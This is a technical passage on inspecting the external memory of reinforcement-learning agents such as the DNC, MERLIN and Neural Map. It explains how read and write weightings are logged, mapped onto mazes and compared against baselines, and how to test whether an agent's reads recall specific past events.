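$L$ and $p_t$ both start at zero, and the diagonal of $L$ stays at zero. If the agent writes nothing at some step, $p_t$ keeps its old value, so the links join consecutive writes even if many steps passed between them.

Suppose an agent writes the green tile to row 2, a turning to row 4 and a dead end to row 1, each with full weight. Then $L(4, 2) = 1$ and $L(1, 4) = 1$. A read head that has just read row 4 can step forward to the dead end or back to the tile:

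$$f^i_t = L_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}, \qquad b^i_t = L_t^{\top} w^{r,i}_{t-1}.$$

(The forward weighting shares its letter with the free gate.) The controller mixes these two weightings with a content lookup $c^{r,i}_t$, using three numbers that sum to one and are called the read mode:

$$w^{r,i}_t = \pi^i_t(1)\, b^i_t + \pi^i_t(2)\, c^{r,i}_t + \pi^i_t(3)\, f^i_t.$$

A head in forward mode ignores its key and moves through the rows in the order they were written, while a head in backward mode moves through them in reverse order.

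The DNC writes before it reads, so it can write a row and read it in the same step. The read vectors go straight to the output at that step and to the controller at the next one. Graves and colleagues used a feedforward controller in some copying tests so that the controller could not store the sequences itself.

### What the logged variables indicate

Between them, these mechanisms leave a far more detailed record than the Neural Map's single attention weighting.

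| Logged variable | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write gate | How much the agent wrote at this step | What it wrote |
| Allocation gate | Whether the agent aimed at a free row (near 1) or one found by content (near 0) | Whether any row was free |
| Erase vector | Which entries of the old content the write removed | How the remaining entries combine with the new material |
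| Free gates and usage | Which rows the program may reuse | Whether the agent can still find their old content |
| Link matrix | The order of the writes | The steps at which they happened |
| Read mode | Whether a head followed the order of writing or searched by content | Whether the content key itself encodes an order |
| Read key and strength | What a head searched for and how selectively | What the numbers in the key mean |
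| Read weighting | How much weight each row had in the read | Whether the rest of the network used the read vector |

Some of these gaps have caused problems in practice. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) examined the DNC's internal activity in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* and found three faults, each of which can also mislead someone inspecting the memory.

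Content lookups spread their weight too evenly across rows because they compare the key with the whole row, including the part that the agent is trying to retrieve. For example, a row of 16 entries, each of size 1, has length 4. If one entry is a tag, a key that specifies only the tag has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the row, even though the tag matches perfectly. If 15 other rows score 0 and the key strength is 5, the tagged row gets about 19 per cent of the weight. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask that hides irrelevant entries of both key and row. With a perfect mask, the tagged row would score 1 and get about 91 per cent. A faint peak in a standard DNC's read weighting may therefore reflect an exact match on the entries the key specified.

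Another fault is that freeing a row lowers its usage but leaves its content in place, so a content lookup can still find it. An inspector who greys out all rows with low usage could therefore hide the row that the agent is reading. Multiplying each row's content by $\psi_t$ fixes this by wiping the row when the agent frees it. The original DNC failed a task in which it had to store and repeat up to 14 sequences using only 16 rows, but a DNC with both wiping and sharper links solved it perfectly.

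The links themselves blur because write weightings are rarely confined to one row, so each write also weakens and contaminates the links between other rows. Following several links in succession compounds the error. If each jump puts 0.9 of the weight on the correct next row, only about 35 per cent is still following the correct sequence after ten jumps. Csordás and Schmidhuber countered this by sharpening the forward and backward weightings, much as Neural SLAM does.

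Without sharpening, a network trained to repeat sequences hardly used its forward links and relied on content lookup. With sharpening, a network trained on the same task used the forward links for every sequence. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the first network had learned to store a counter with each item and search for the next number. If so, it was recalling items by order even though its logged read mode was content lookup.

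The researchers also could not determine how the original DNC handled short versions of the task. It may have used a different key for each repetition, but this was hard to prove. Although they had logs of every address and gate, the keys and written vectors were hard to interpret, so they could not tell what the network was searching for.

### MERLIN's predictor and policy

Wayne and colleagues describe MERLIN's memory as a simplification of the DNC's. They removed the link matrix, the allocation gate and the write key. The program writes the record from step $t$ to row $t$, so writing is append-only, and every read is a content lookup. They tested an agent with the full DNC memory on only one task, a short card game, because the resources needed for the link matrix grow with the square of the number of rows. With the 1,350 rows that MERLIN uses in 3D environments, the matrix would have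 over 1.8 million entries.

MERLIN consists of two networks. A predictor compresses what the agent perceives and stores it, and a policy chooses the actions. Each has an LSTM of its own. One step runs as follows:

1. The predictor starts from its LSTM state and its last reads and computes a prior, a probability distribution over what the next compressed record will be.
2. Encoders turn the new observation into a vector. The observation comprises a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the agent's own velocity, its last action and reward, and any text instruction.
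3. The predictor uses this vector to correct the prior. The corrected distribution is the posterior, and the program draws the state variable $z_t$ from it, a vector of 200 numbers.
4. The policy receives $z_t$, makes one read from the store and picks an action.
5. The predictor's LSTM takes in $z_t$, the action and its previous reads, and makes three new reads.
6. The program writes $z_t$ to row $t$.

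Reading comes before writing, so unlike the DNC, MERLIN can't read a record in the step that produced it.

The random draw adds noise to $z_t$, so the same view in the same situation gives slightly different rows. An inspector can avoid this by also logging the mean of the posterior. More importantly, the posterior also depends on earlier reads and on the LSTM state. Row 60 can therefore contain the colour of a tile that the agent saw at step 3, just as a Neural Map agent can copy a colour from cell to cell. The row number gives the exact time of writing, but the event recorded in the row may have happened earlier.

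### What MERLIN's predictor learns to store

The predictor learns by maximising a quantity called the variational lower bound, here summed over the steps of a run:

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(o_t, R_t \mid z_t)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q_t \,\|\, p_t\,\big] \Big).$$

The first term is large when decoder networks can reconstruct the observation $o_t$ from $z_t$ and also predict the return $R_t$, the discounted sum of future rewards. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to measure how far apart the prior $p_t$ and the posterior $q_t$ are, so it favours records that the predictor could have forecast from its memory.

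This objective makes some later findings unsurprising. Decoding a wall's colour from a row written while the agent faced that wall mostly confirms that training worked, because a decoder had to reconstruct the whole image from the same numbers during training. Decoding the position of an out-of-sight goal is more informative, since no decoder was trained to output the goal's coordinates.

The balance between the terms also affects what the rows contain. Wayne and colleagues varied the weight on return prediction from 0.1 to 1,000. With very low weights, the state variable became insensitive to reward, and with very high ones, it lost information from the other senses. The agent performed best at intermediate weights, though not at the weight that gave the cleanest reconstructed images.

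Each row has a second half, also of 200 numbers, which the program fills in afterwards. This retroactive update adds a discounted sum of the later state variables, so that the full row becomes

$$\Big[\, z_t,\;\; (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t' > t} \gamma^{\,t'-t-1}\, z_{t'} \Big].$$

(This follows the step-by-step update rule in the paper; the formula in its main text differs by a constant factor of $\gamma$.) In the navigation tasks, $\gamma$ is 0.96 and the agent takes 15 steps a second. About half of the total weight falls on the first 17 steps after the record and 95 per cent on the first 75, which take five seconds. The second half of the row is therefore a blurred summary of the next five seconds. This summary gives MERLIN a partial substitute for the DNC's forward links. For example, a record made at a doorway comes to include a trace of the goal the agent reached shortly afterwards.

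The second half of row 20 is empty at step 20 and keeps changing for several seconds afterward, so a decoder that finds the goal in row 20 may be using information from step 60. An inspector should therefore note when a row was copied as well as when the agent wrote it.

The update also affects reads, because MERLIN compares each 400-number key with the whole row. The agent can therefore retrieve a row because of what happened after it was first written. Suppose a key's two halves have equal magnitude, and its first half exactly matches the first half of a new row. The cosine similarity is only about 0.71, since the row's second half is still zero. If the next few seconds match the second half of the key, the similarity rises towards 1, although the row's first half hasn't changed.

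A row's number matches the time step it stores only until the memory is full. A 90-second navigation run takes 1,350 steps and exactly fills the memory. In another task, the agent searches three pools for hidden platforms over six minutes, which takes 5,400 steps. In such runs, the program overwrites the row that has received the least total weight from the read heads. Which rows survive therefore depends on the agent's own reads, so the inspector has to log which step each row currently represents.

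### Which training signal shaped which read

Wayne and colleagues trained the policy with policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that led to higher returns than expected. They blocked these gradients from passing into the predictor. The policy's one read head therefore learned to retrieve memories useful for choosing actions, while the predictor's three read heads learned to retrieve memories useful for predicting observations and returns.

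If a predictor head attends to the doorway before the goal, the doorway was useful for prediction, but the policy may not have used it. What the predictor reads can reach the policy only through the next state variable, $z_{t+1}$, and the policy also has its own read and LSTM state. The policy's read head is therefore the better place to start when finding out what an action depended on, although the more striking published patterns come from the predictor's heads.

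Wayne and colleagues blocked the training signal from passing from decisions back to the writes to test whether a memory could be useful without it. Removing the block made little difference to the scores. A version with no separate policy memory, in which the action network received the predictor's state and reads, also performed about as well.

In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) used a similar layout for a simplified successor, the Reconstructive Memory Agent. It has one LSTM controller and three read heads, and it writes the state variable to row $t$. The policy network receives the same three read vectors as the rest of the system. An inspector therefore has only one set of reads to log, but can no longer tell which reads served prediction and which served action.

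### The comparison agents

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents that learn everything from reward and return prediction. RL-LSTM has the same encoders as MERLIN, followed by an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, and no external memory. RL-MEM adds an external memory. Its write vector at each step is a linear function of the LSTM's output, and the program puts this vector in the next row of the memory.

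| | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | MERLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store in 3D tasks | None | 1,350 rows of 200 numbers | 1,350 rows of 400 numbers |
| New record | None | Output of the LSTM | State variable, later joined by the retroactive sum |
| Read heads | None | Three | Three in the predictor, one in the policy |
| What trains the records | Not applicable | Reward and return prediction | Reconstruction, prediction and return prediction |

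If MERLIN's rows are easier to interpret than an LSTM state, the reason could be the table of separate rows or the objective that forces each row to describe a scene. RL-MEM is useful for separating these explanations because it has the table without the objective.

RL-MEM is still an imperfect control. All three agents learn from windows of 20 steps (1.3 seconds), and gradients don't pass between windows, so the error from a wrong choice at step 60 can't directly teach RL-MEM to write the indicator differently at step 3. MERLIN has the same limit but learns to write a good record within each step, by reconstructing what is in view. Illegible rows in RL-MEM's memory might therefore mean that it never learned to store the relevant fact, rather than that it stored the fact in an obscure form. MERLIN outscored both comparison agents on the navigation tasks.

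### How much of a read comes from the best match

With 1,350 rows, a content lookup can single out one row clearly and still take most of its weight from elsewhere. Suppose one row has a similarity of 0.9 to the key and the other 1,349 have a similarity of 0.1. With a key strength of 5, the best row's weight is

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.9}}{e^{5 \times 0.9} + 1349\, e^{5 \times 0.1}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1349\, e^{-4}} \approx 0.039.$$

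The best match gets only about 4 per cent of the read, even though it has about 55 times the weight of any other row and would stand out on a plot scaled to the largest value. For it to get half the read, the key strength would have to be about 9, since $\ln(1349)/0.8 \approx 9.0$, and for 90 per cent, nearly 12. The gap between the similarities matters as much as the strength. If the other rows scored 0.7 instead of 0.1, the best match would need a strength of about 36 to get half.

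Consecutive views often look alike, so the read weight can be split among many similar rows. If the agent faced the green tile for 20 steps and all 20 rows score 0.9, at a strength of 5 each row receives only 2.3 per cent of the weight, but together they receive 45 per cent. Adding up the weights over a short stretch of time gives a fairer measure of what the agent retrieved than picking the top row.

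Empty rows have the opposite effect. MERLIN's store starts as zeros, and a lookup covers every row, including those not yet written. The formula for cosine similarity divides by zero for an empty row, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator, as Csordás and Schmidhuber note, which makes the similarity 0. Suppose the agent has written 100 rows, one scoring 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and the strength is again 5. The 1,250 empty rows receive 83 per cent of the weight and the best match receives 6 per cent. But the empty rows add only zeros to the read vector, so its content comes entirely from the written rows, among which the best match has 36 per cent of the weight.

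The row with the most weight can matter even if its share of the weighting is small, because the contributions of many unrelated rows partly cancel when the program averages them, and later layers can amplify a faint but distinctive signal. An inspector who has logged the rows and weightings can recompute the read without that row to check how much the read vector depends on it.

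## Logging reads and plotting them in space

To draw a logged read weighting as a map, the experimenter needs a location for every row. For a store like MERLIN's, those locations have to come from a separate log of the agent's movements. Wayne and colleagues matched rows to positions this way, and the procedure below extends theirs to stores that reuse rows.

1. At every step, save the agent's position, heading and action, the read weighting of each head, and the write weighting. If the store overwrites rows, save the write and erase vectors too.
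2. Assign each row the position where the agent stood when it wrote the row.
3. Remove the rows that the agent has not yet written, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and record how much weight this removed.
4. Divide the floor plan into cells, add up the weights of all rows written in each cell, and colour the cell by the total. Draw a separate map for each head.
5. Repeat this over many mazes and several independently trained agents.

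The removed weight can be large. In the earlier example of a MERLIN store with 100 written rows, the empty rows received 83 per cent of the read weight, so a rescaled map would show the other 17 per cent as if it were the whole read. The logs are large but manageable. MERLIN has four read heads and 1,350 rows, so a run of 1,350 steps produces about 7.3 million read weights, and 200 runs take up just under 6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

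Plotting row number against time is a useful step before drawing any map. Graves and colleagues did this for a DNC that had to answer questions about routes on the London Underground. Their plot shows the network filling a separate row for each connection on the Underground map, and the read heads returning to those rows during the answer. With append-only writing, a head that always reads the latest rows appears as a diagonal band, a pattern that is easy to miss on a floor plan.

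Maps from different random mazes can't simply be averaged, because the same cell may be a corridor in one and a wall in another. The experimenter has to convert them to a common measure first, such as distance from the agent or from the goal. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, did this for transformers that received a record of exploratory moves and then had to choose the best action from a given location. They plotted the influence of each stored move on the choice against its distance from that location and from the goal, averaging over 50 tree-shaped mazes. Moves near either end of the route had a strong influence, and those in between had little or none. (Fang and Rajan measured influence with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input contributes to an output, so their curves are not read weightings.)

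Results from fifty mazes show that the pattern holds across environments, but not that another training run would produce it. Fang and Rajan trained five models and based their main analysis on the best one. The sample size for a claim about what training tends to produce is the number of trained agents, regardless of how many mazes each one runs.

### Tracing a read back to past writes

A row has a single position only if the agent wrote to it once. A DNC may write to the same row many times and spread each write over several rows. The formulas below give the exact contribution of every past write. They are derived from the equations published by Graves and colleagues, but have not themselves been published.

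Let $v_s$ be the vector that the agent writes at step $s$, $e_s$ the erase vector and $w^w_s(i)$ the write weighting of row $i$. If the store starts out empty, applying the erase-and-add rule over and over gives, for entry $j$ of row $i$,

$$M_t(i,j) = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}(i,j)\, v_s(j), \qquad A_{t,s}(i,j) = w^w_s(i) \prod_{u=s+1}^{t} \big(1 - w^w_u(i)\, e_u(j)\big).$$

The coefficient $A$ is the amount added at step $s$ multiplied by the fraction that survived each later erasure. A read with weighting $w^r_t$ then returns

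$$r_t(j) = \sum_{s \le t} B_{t,s}(j)\, v_s(j), \qquad B_{t,s}(j) = \sum_i w^r_t(i)\, A_{t,s}(i,j).$$

Suppose the agent writes to one row from three places, and at step 80 a head reads that row with a weight of 0.6. For one entry of the row, the coefficients might be:

| Step | Place | Write weighting | Erase value | Coefficient in the row | Coefficient in the read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Entrance | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.243 |
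| 40 | Junction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 70 | Dead end | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

If the experimenter assigned the row to the place where it was last written, the map would show the whole 0.6 at the dead end, which has the smallest coefficient of the three.

The coefficients in the row sum to 1.055 rather than 1, because the last write added 20 per cent of a new vector but erased only 10 per cent of the old content. They also differ from entry to entry, since the erase vector does. To get one number per step for a map, the experimenter can measure how far each write moved the read vector in the direction it ended up pointing:

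$$\text{share}_s = \frac{\sum_j r_t(j)\, B_{t,s}(j)\, v_s(j)}{\sum_j r_t(j)^2}.$$

These shares sum to one as long as the read vector isn't zero. A negative share means the write's contribution opposed the rest of the read. In the modified DNC that wipes rows when the agent frees them, each factor in the product for $A$ must also include the retention value $\psi_u(i)$.

Cherepanov and colleagues published a special case of the DNC formula for ELMUR, in which the write weighting is $\lambda$ and every erase value is 1. After $k$ overwrites, the row's original content has the coefficient $(1-\lambda)^k$, and the $u$-th new vector has $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-u}$. ELMUR updates its store once per segment of the run, so each write belongs to a stretch of the agent's path rather than a single point.

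Similar algebra works for some recurrent networks without an external memory. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) and *LaTIM* (2025) unroll the state of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, into contributions from each past input. This is difficult to use because it produces so many attention matrices. The 2024 paper estimates that a Mamba layer has about $100N$ times as many as a transformer layer, where $N$ is the size of the state that each channel keeps.

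All these formulas give the step at which a vector entered the memory, but the information in the vector may be older. DNC, Neural Map and MERLIN can each copy what they have read into a new record. ELMUR computes each new vector partly from the old content of the same row, so that content can persist longer than the factor $(1-\lambda)^k$ implies.

A record can also contain information that the network computed later. In Fang and Rajan's gridworld models, each memory entry began as a record of one move, but by the second layer it also encoded the direction of the goal. A model could therefore get the goal's direction by reading an entry close to its own position, and a map of that read would not reveal that the model had used information about the goal.

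### MERLIN's three read heads

Wayne and colleagues carried out the best-known analysis of this kind, on MERLIN's predictor. Each maze measured 15 by 15 units and had one fixed goal and up to seven rooms. For 90 seconds, the program moved the agent to a random starting point each time it reached the goal.

Five trained agents ran through the same 200 test mazes. Wayne and colleagues discarded the first 100 steps of each run to ensure the agent had already found the goal at least once, and kept only returns to the goal that took at least 50 steps. This left at least 1,200 returns per agent. For the last 50 steps of each return, they measured the distance between the goal and the centre of mass of each head's read, which is the weighted average position of its rows.

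According to the main text, one head read memories from places just ahead of the agent, another read memories from around the goal, and the third alternated between waypoints, particularly doorways near the room with the goal. The methods section describes the heads slightly differently, with one focused around the agent's current position and the other two reading from positions closer to the goal. It also states that one head's reads stayed slightly closer to the goal than the agent was, which fits "just ahead". It doesn't mention doorways, and the evidence for those is a set of example maps, because the measurement across the five agents covers only distance from the goal.

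The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so the head that reads near the goal in one agent may have a different number in another. Wayne and colleagues therefore labelled each agent's heads by whether they read far from the goal, midway or close to it. Any three heads that differ at all can be ordered this way, so the evidence for specialisation is the size of the gaps between the heads and how consistently those gaps appear in all five agents.

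The curves describe only the agents' slower returns to the goal, and quick ones might involve different reads. MERLIN reached the goal about 24 times per run in these mazes, or once every 56 steps. At that rate, 200 runs contain about 4,800 visits, so the 1,200 selected returns would be only a quarter of them.

MERLIN's retroactive update makes the doorway pattern harder to interpret. The update can add a trace of the goal to a row written in a doorway. If the head's key resembled that trace, the map would show a read at the doorway even though the key had matched information about the goal.

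### When the centre of mass is misleading

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on rows written at (2, 3), (10, 3) and (6, 11). The centre of mass is

$$\big(0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6,\;\; 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 11\big) = (4.8,\, 3.8).$$

The agent stored nothing at the centre of mass, and the nearest of the three records is 2.9 units away. If the goal happened to be at (5, 4), the centre of mass would be only 0.3 units from it, and the head would look like an excellent goal detector.

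This matters for MERLIN's "midway" head. A head that split its weight between rows near the agent and rows near the goal would have its centre of mass between the two, whether or not there was a doorway there. A head that favoured no rows might too. If the rows and the goals covered a 15 by 15 arena evenly, a head that read every row equally would have its centre of mass about 5.7 units from the goal on average, while the rows themselves would average about 7.8 units from the goal.

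The weighted mean distance avoids the problem by measuring each row's distance $d_i$ from the goal before averaging:

$$\bar{d} = \sum_i w(i)\, d_i.$$

In the example with the goal at (5, 4), the mean distance from the goal is 4.1 units. The centre of mass is never further from the goal than this, and the more a read is scattered around the goal, the more the centre of mass understates that distance.

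A mean distance of 4 could still come from one record 4 units away or from two equally weighted records at 0 and 8. Entropy distinguishes these cases by measuring how widely the read is spread. If $q(c)$ is the total weight of the rows written in cell $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c q(c) \ln q(c),$$

and $e^H$ is the equivalent number of equally weighted cells. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $H$ is 0.90 and $e^H$ is about 2.5. It is better to calculate entropy over cells than over rows, since an agent that stands still for 20 steps writes 20 rows in one place, and a read spread over all of them is still a read of that place.

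Neither number measures how much of the weight falls on rows written near a doorway. A natural way to measure this is to take the share of the weight on rows written within, say, one unit of a doorway and average it over all the returns.

### What to compare a read map with

An agent that constantly walks through doorways will write many rows there, so even a head that picked rows at random would often read rows written there. A read map needs a baseline that shows how much of the pattern random reads would produce.

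The simplest baseline shuffles the weights among the rows written so far. This keeps the entropy over rows the same but breaks the connection between weight and place. If 10 per cent of the rows come from within one unit of the goal, a shuffled head will put 10 per cent of its weight there on average. A head that puts 40 per cent there is reading those rows four times as much as expected by chance. Neighbouring rows tend to have similar weights, so shuffling the weights one by one underestimates the chance variation. Shifting the whole weighting along the list of rows by a random number of steps keeps that similarity.

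A second baseline gives all the weight to the most recent rows. The agent wrote these rows near its current position, so recency alone could produce a head that appears to track that position. But such a head would mostly read rows written just behind the agent. MERLIN's first head read from places slightly closer to the goal than the agent was, which is evidence against pure recency, although recency with a little extra weight on rows near the goal could produce the same pattern.

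In MERLIN's task, just after the program moves the agent to a new starting point, the latest rows in memory are those written as it reached the goal. A head that always read the last 20 rows would therefore look like a goal head for about the first second of each return. In a return of exactly 50 steps, that first second falls within the period that Wayne and colleagues plotted.

Visual similarity is the hardest baseline to beat. MERLIN finds rows by comparing a key with their content, and nearby views usually look alike. Suppose the key describes only the current view. Rows written within one unit of the agent might have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, rows three units away 0.7, and rows more than six units away 0.4. With a key strength of 10, each nearby row receives $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ times the weight of a row three units away and $e^{5.5} \approx 245$ times the weight of a row more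 than six units away. On a floor plan, these weights appear as a compact spot around the agent, even if neither the key nor the rows contain coordinates.

Work on animal navigation gives a reason to take this seriously. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model on images that a simulated animal would see as it moved. The model learned features that change slowly over time, then recoded them so that few units were active at once. Some units responded only at a particular place, as place cells in the brain do, and others only to a particular heading or view. Which type developed depended only on how the simulated animal moved.

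To build this baseline, the experimenter can replace each read weighting with one based on how similar the current image is to each stored image, as measured by an encoder not used in the agent's training. The key strength should be set so that the new weighting has the same entropy as the real one. If the resulting map looks the same as the real map, the real map is not evidence that the agent looks up places rather than images that look similar.

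Some mazes make it easier to tell whether the lookup depends on appearance or place. If it depends on appearance, two identical corridors in different parts of the maze should both attract reads. A single corridor seen from opposite ends should attract reads from both directions only if the lookup depends on place, so the log should also include the agent's heading. MERLIN's mazes were poorly suited to this test because each corridor had distinct floor and wall patterns that could serve as the basis for the lookup.

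### Where the agent stands when it reads a row

The maps so far show where the agent wrote the rows that it reads at a given moment. The reverse plot shows where the agent stands when it reads one particular row. Wayne and colleagues call this the row's spatial receptive field, after the term for the part of space that a neuron responds to.

They divided one of the large mazes into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. For each memory row written after the agent first reached the goal, they averaged one predictor head's read weighting over the steps the agent spent in each cell. For the most active rows, they plotted the 10% of cells with the highest averages. Most rows were read near where the agent had first written them.

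This result comes from a single episode. The grid has 2,500 cells and a run lasts 1,350 steps, so even an agent that never revisited a cell would cover only 54 per cent of them. Many of the averages must therefore be based on very few reads. Choosing the most active rows and cells also makes any pattern look sharper than it is.

Either recency or visual similarity could produce fields like these. An agent that reads a row just after writing it is still nearby, and one that returns to the same place sees the same view. Leaving out reads from the first few seconds after each write would remove the effect of recency. Including visits to the same place from a new direction would help separate the effect of location from that of visual similarity.

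The two kinds of plot can also differ in a useful way. If a head retrieved the goal's location wherever the agent was in the maze, a map of where the rows were written would show a tight cluster, while the receptive fields of those rows would stretch along every route to the goal.

### Neural Map's attention to the indicator

In Neural Map, each read weight belongs to a cell, so the experimenter can plot the weights without matching rows to positions. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov did this for one example episode in the indicator maze. The indicator was blue, so the agent had to find the teal goal. When the red goal came into view, the context read put a little weight on the cell where the agent had observed the indicator. When the teal goal first appeared, the context read put much more weight on that cell.

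Parisotto and Salakhutdinov conclude that the agent used the context read to keep track of the indicator. The timing supports this, since attention shifted to the right cell when the colour became relevant. The difference in brightness is harder to explain, because the agent needs to know the colour just as much when it meets the wrong goal. It may come from only a small difference in the underlying scores, as in the earlier example of a nearly empty map.

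The episode covers two of the four possible combinations of indicator and goal. If attention with a green indicator were strong for the red goal, which would then be the correct one, the strength of the read would depend on whether the goal matched the indicator. If it were strong for the teal goal again, the strength would depend on the colour of the goal alone. Averaging the indicator cell's weight over several hundred episodes of each combination would show which is true. The experimenter would also need to compare this weight with the weight on other cells near the entrance, which the agent visited at about the same time.

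### Reads that have a location by design

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) indexes each memory by where and when the agent recorded it. A pointer moves through this store in small steps, much as the agent moves through the maze, and the memories it reaches enter the context of a transformer that picks the actions. The read map is very easy to draw because it is the path of the pointer. Since the pointer is in only one place at a time, the map doesn't need a centre of mass, which could be misleading. The designers fixed the layout of the store, while training determines where the pointer goes.

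Strauss and colleagues first trained the agent on a small memory maze with a context of 64 entries and then on a larger one with a context of 5. The agent reached an average return of 0.95 after 0.59 million further steps, while an agent without a pointer took 1.38 million.

The agent without a pointer eventually solved the task, even though the cue had long since left its context of three or five entries. Sometimes it waited for a different length of time after each cue, so that the part of its input that encodes time also indicated the cue. Other times it turned right and back every two steps after one cue but not the other, so that its most recent observations always showed which cue it had seen. A log of reads would not show either strategy. To find them, the experimenter has to compare the agent's actions and movements after each cue, so the log should record these along with the memory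 accesses.

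## Testing whether reads recall particular past events

A read map can show that an agent reads rows it wrote near the entrance, but the agent may have passed the entrance many times. To test for recall of a single event, the experimenter has to choose the event before looking at the reads and use a task in which the event stops mattering for a while and then matters again.

Let $E$ be the rows that the agent wrote while the event was in view, and $C$ an equal number of rows from a control event. When the event becomes relevant, the experimenter compares their read weights:

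$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} w_t(i)}{\sum_{i \in E} w_t(i) + \sum_{i \in C} w_t(i)}.$$

A value of 0.5 means no preference. In a content lookup, the other rows cancel out of this ratio, so it can be compared between short and long runs. The experimenter should also calculate $S$ at steps where the event is irrelevant, because a head that favours striking views would score highly there too.

| Control event | Explanation it tests | Example |
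|---|---|---|
| Equally old | The head reads rows of a certain age | The view just before or after the indicator |
| Equally similar | The head reads anything that resembles its key | A second green tile with no bearing on the goals |
| Equally rewarded | The head reads rows associated with reward | If the event earned a reward, an unrelated find worth the same |

In a simulator, the same run can provide a control for all of these. The experimenter saves the state of the agent and the maze just before the cue, then continues the run once with each possible cue. Both continuations start with the same store, so every row has the same age, content and reward history in each. If the reads move from one event to the other, the cue must have moved them. (MERLIN draws random numbers at each step, so it would need the same draws in both continuations, or an average over many.)

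### MERLIN's card game and object-value task

Wayne and colleagues had MERLIN play a game of pairs with 16 face-down cards that hide eight pairs of handwritten characters. Each move reveals one card briefly, and the agent scores a point if two consecutive moves reveal a pair. The program rotates, shifts and enlarges the picture slightly each time, so two views of a character rarely match exactly. The limit is 24 moves, which is the most a perfect player needs to see every card (16 moves) and go back to the first card of each pair (8 moves).

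The agent's observation includes its last action, the position of the card, so each row links a picture to a position. In the published example, the agent turns over a card at step 5, reads the row for the matching card it saw earlier, and selects that card at step 6. MERLIN reads before it writes, so the row it reads at step 5 can't be its record of the current view.

The timing is what we would expect from recall, but the example covers only one game and lacks an equally similar control. A row from an earlier look at the current card could serve as that control, because it would match the picture just as well but give a useless position. A perfect player never has to choose between two equally similar rows before scoring, so the experimenter would have to force some moves to create that choice.

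In the object-value task, the agent spends 90 seconds in an arena with eight kinds of object, each worth +2 or −1 points throughout the run. Once the agent has consumed all the objects worth +2, the eight objects reappear in new positions. For each object consumed in 50 runs, Wayne and colleagues looked three steps earlier and found the memory row with the largest weight from any read head. The agent had more often consumed the same object than a different one in the 15 steps after writing that row.

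This measure has a high chance level. An agent that has learned the values mostly eats good objects, and a run can have as few as two good kinds. If the agent eats both equally often, a randomly chosen earlier meal is the same kind as the next one half the time.

The 15-step window creates a more serious problem. If the head reads any of the last 12 rows, the window extends to the upcoming meal, and the read counts as a match. Wayne and colleagues do not mention excluding these rows. A head that always read the newest row would therefore get a perfect score without recalling anything. Excluding the last 12 rows would fix this. Comparing objects of equal value would show whether the head distinguishes the objects or only their rewards.

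### Recall after a distraction

MERLIN's T-maze separates the event from its use more clearly. In the first phase, the agent collects apples in a maze where each arm ends in a room containing a random object. It can't consume these objects, and they have no value yet. In the second phase, it collects more apples along a corridor. The program then returns it to the maze, where both rooms are now shut and a glass box displays one of the two objects. The agent can open only one door, and gets 10 points for the displayed object or loses 3 for the other.

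MERLIN learned this task, while RL-LSTM and RL-MEM chose at random. In the published example, when the agent saw the box, its policy's read gave the most weight to a row written in the first phase, as the agent approached the object that matched the one in the box. The other object is a good control for age and reward, since the agent saw it in the same phase and also got no reward for it. It doesn't control for similarity, because only one of the objects matches the one in the box.

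Wayne and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the correct arm almost perfectly from the memory reads at the start of the third phase. The figure caption gives a sample size of 1,000, while the methods section describes a dataset of 2,000 episodes, from which they removed those where the agent didn't reach the final goal. The difference hardly affects the result, because at 99 per cent accuracy the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 episodes and 0.2 with 2,000.

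However, the classifier used the predictor's three reads, while the example shows the policy's read, so the two results don't establish that the policy's read contained the correct arm. A forked run would test this directly by displaying the other object in the box and checking whether the policy's read moved to the other room.

Hung and colleagues tested the Reconstructive Memory Agent with a similar delay. The agent faces a coloured square for 5 seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds and then has to choose the same colour from four squares. At 15 steps a second, the final phase starts at about step 526. At that step, one head in the published example focused on rows from the first few steps, when the agent was looking at the square.

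Some of that focus comes from the design, because this agent's lookup keeps only the 50 best-matching rows and gives the rest zero weight. Fewer than a tenth of the 525 rows already written could therefore contribute, and training determined which ones did. But the square always appears at the start, so a head that had learned to read the oldest rows at the beginning of the final phase would produce the same plot.

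In the active version, the square is placed at random in two connected rooms, and the agent has to find it. A plot of one run shows that in the final phase, the largest read weights fell on the moments when the agent had faced the square. The rest of the agent's path through the rooms provides control events of nearly the same age, because the whole first phase lasts only 5 seconds. That phase also contains no rewards, so the result counts against simple rules based on either age or reward.

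### Reads that assign credit

The agent in the active version also used its reads to learn. An agent that finds the square gets no reward for it until more than 30 seconds later, and in the meantime it collects a varying number of apples worth 5 points each. This variation makes it hard to learn that looking for the square was worthwhile. Hung and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2019) addressed this with temporal value transport, which gives extra reward during training to past steps that the agent later reads from memory.

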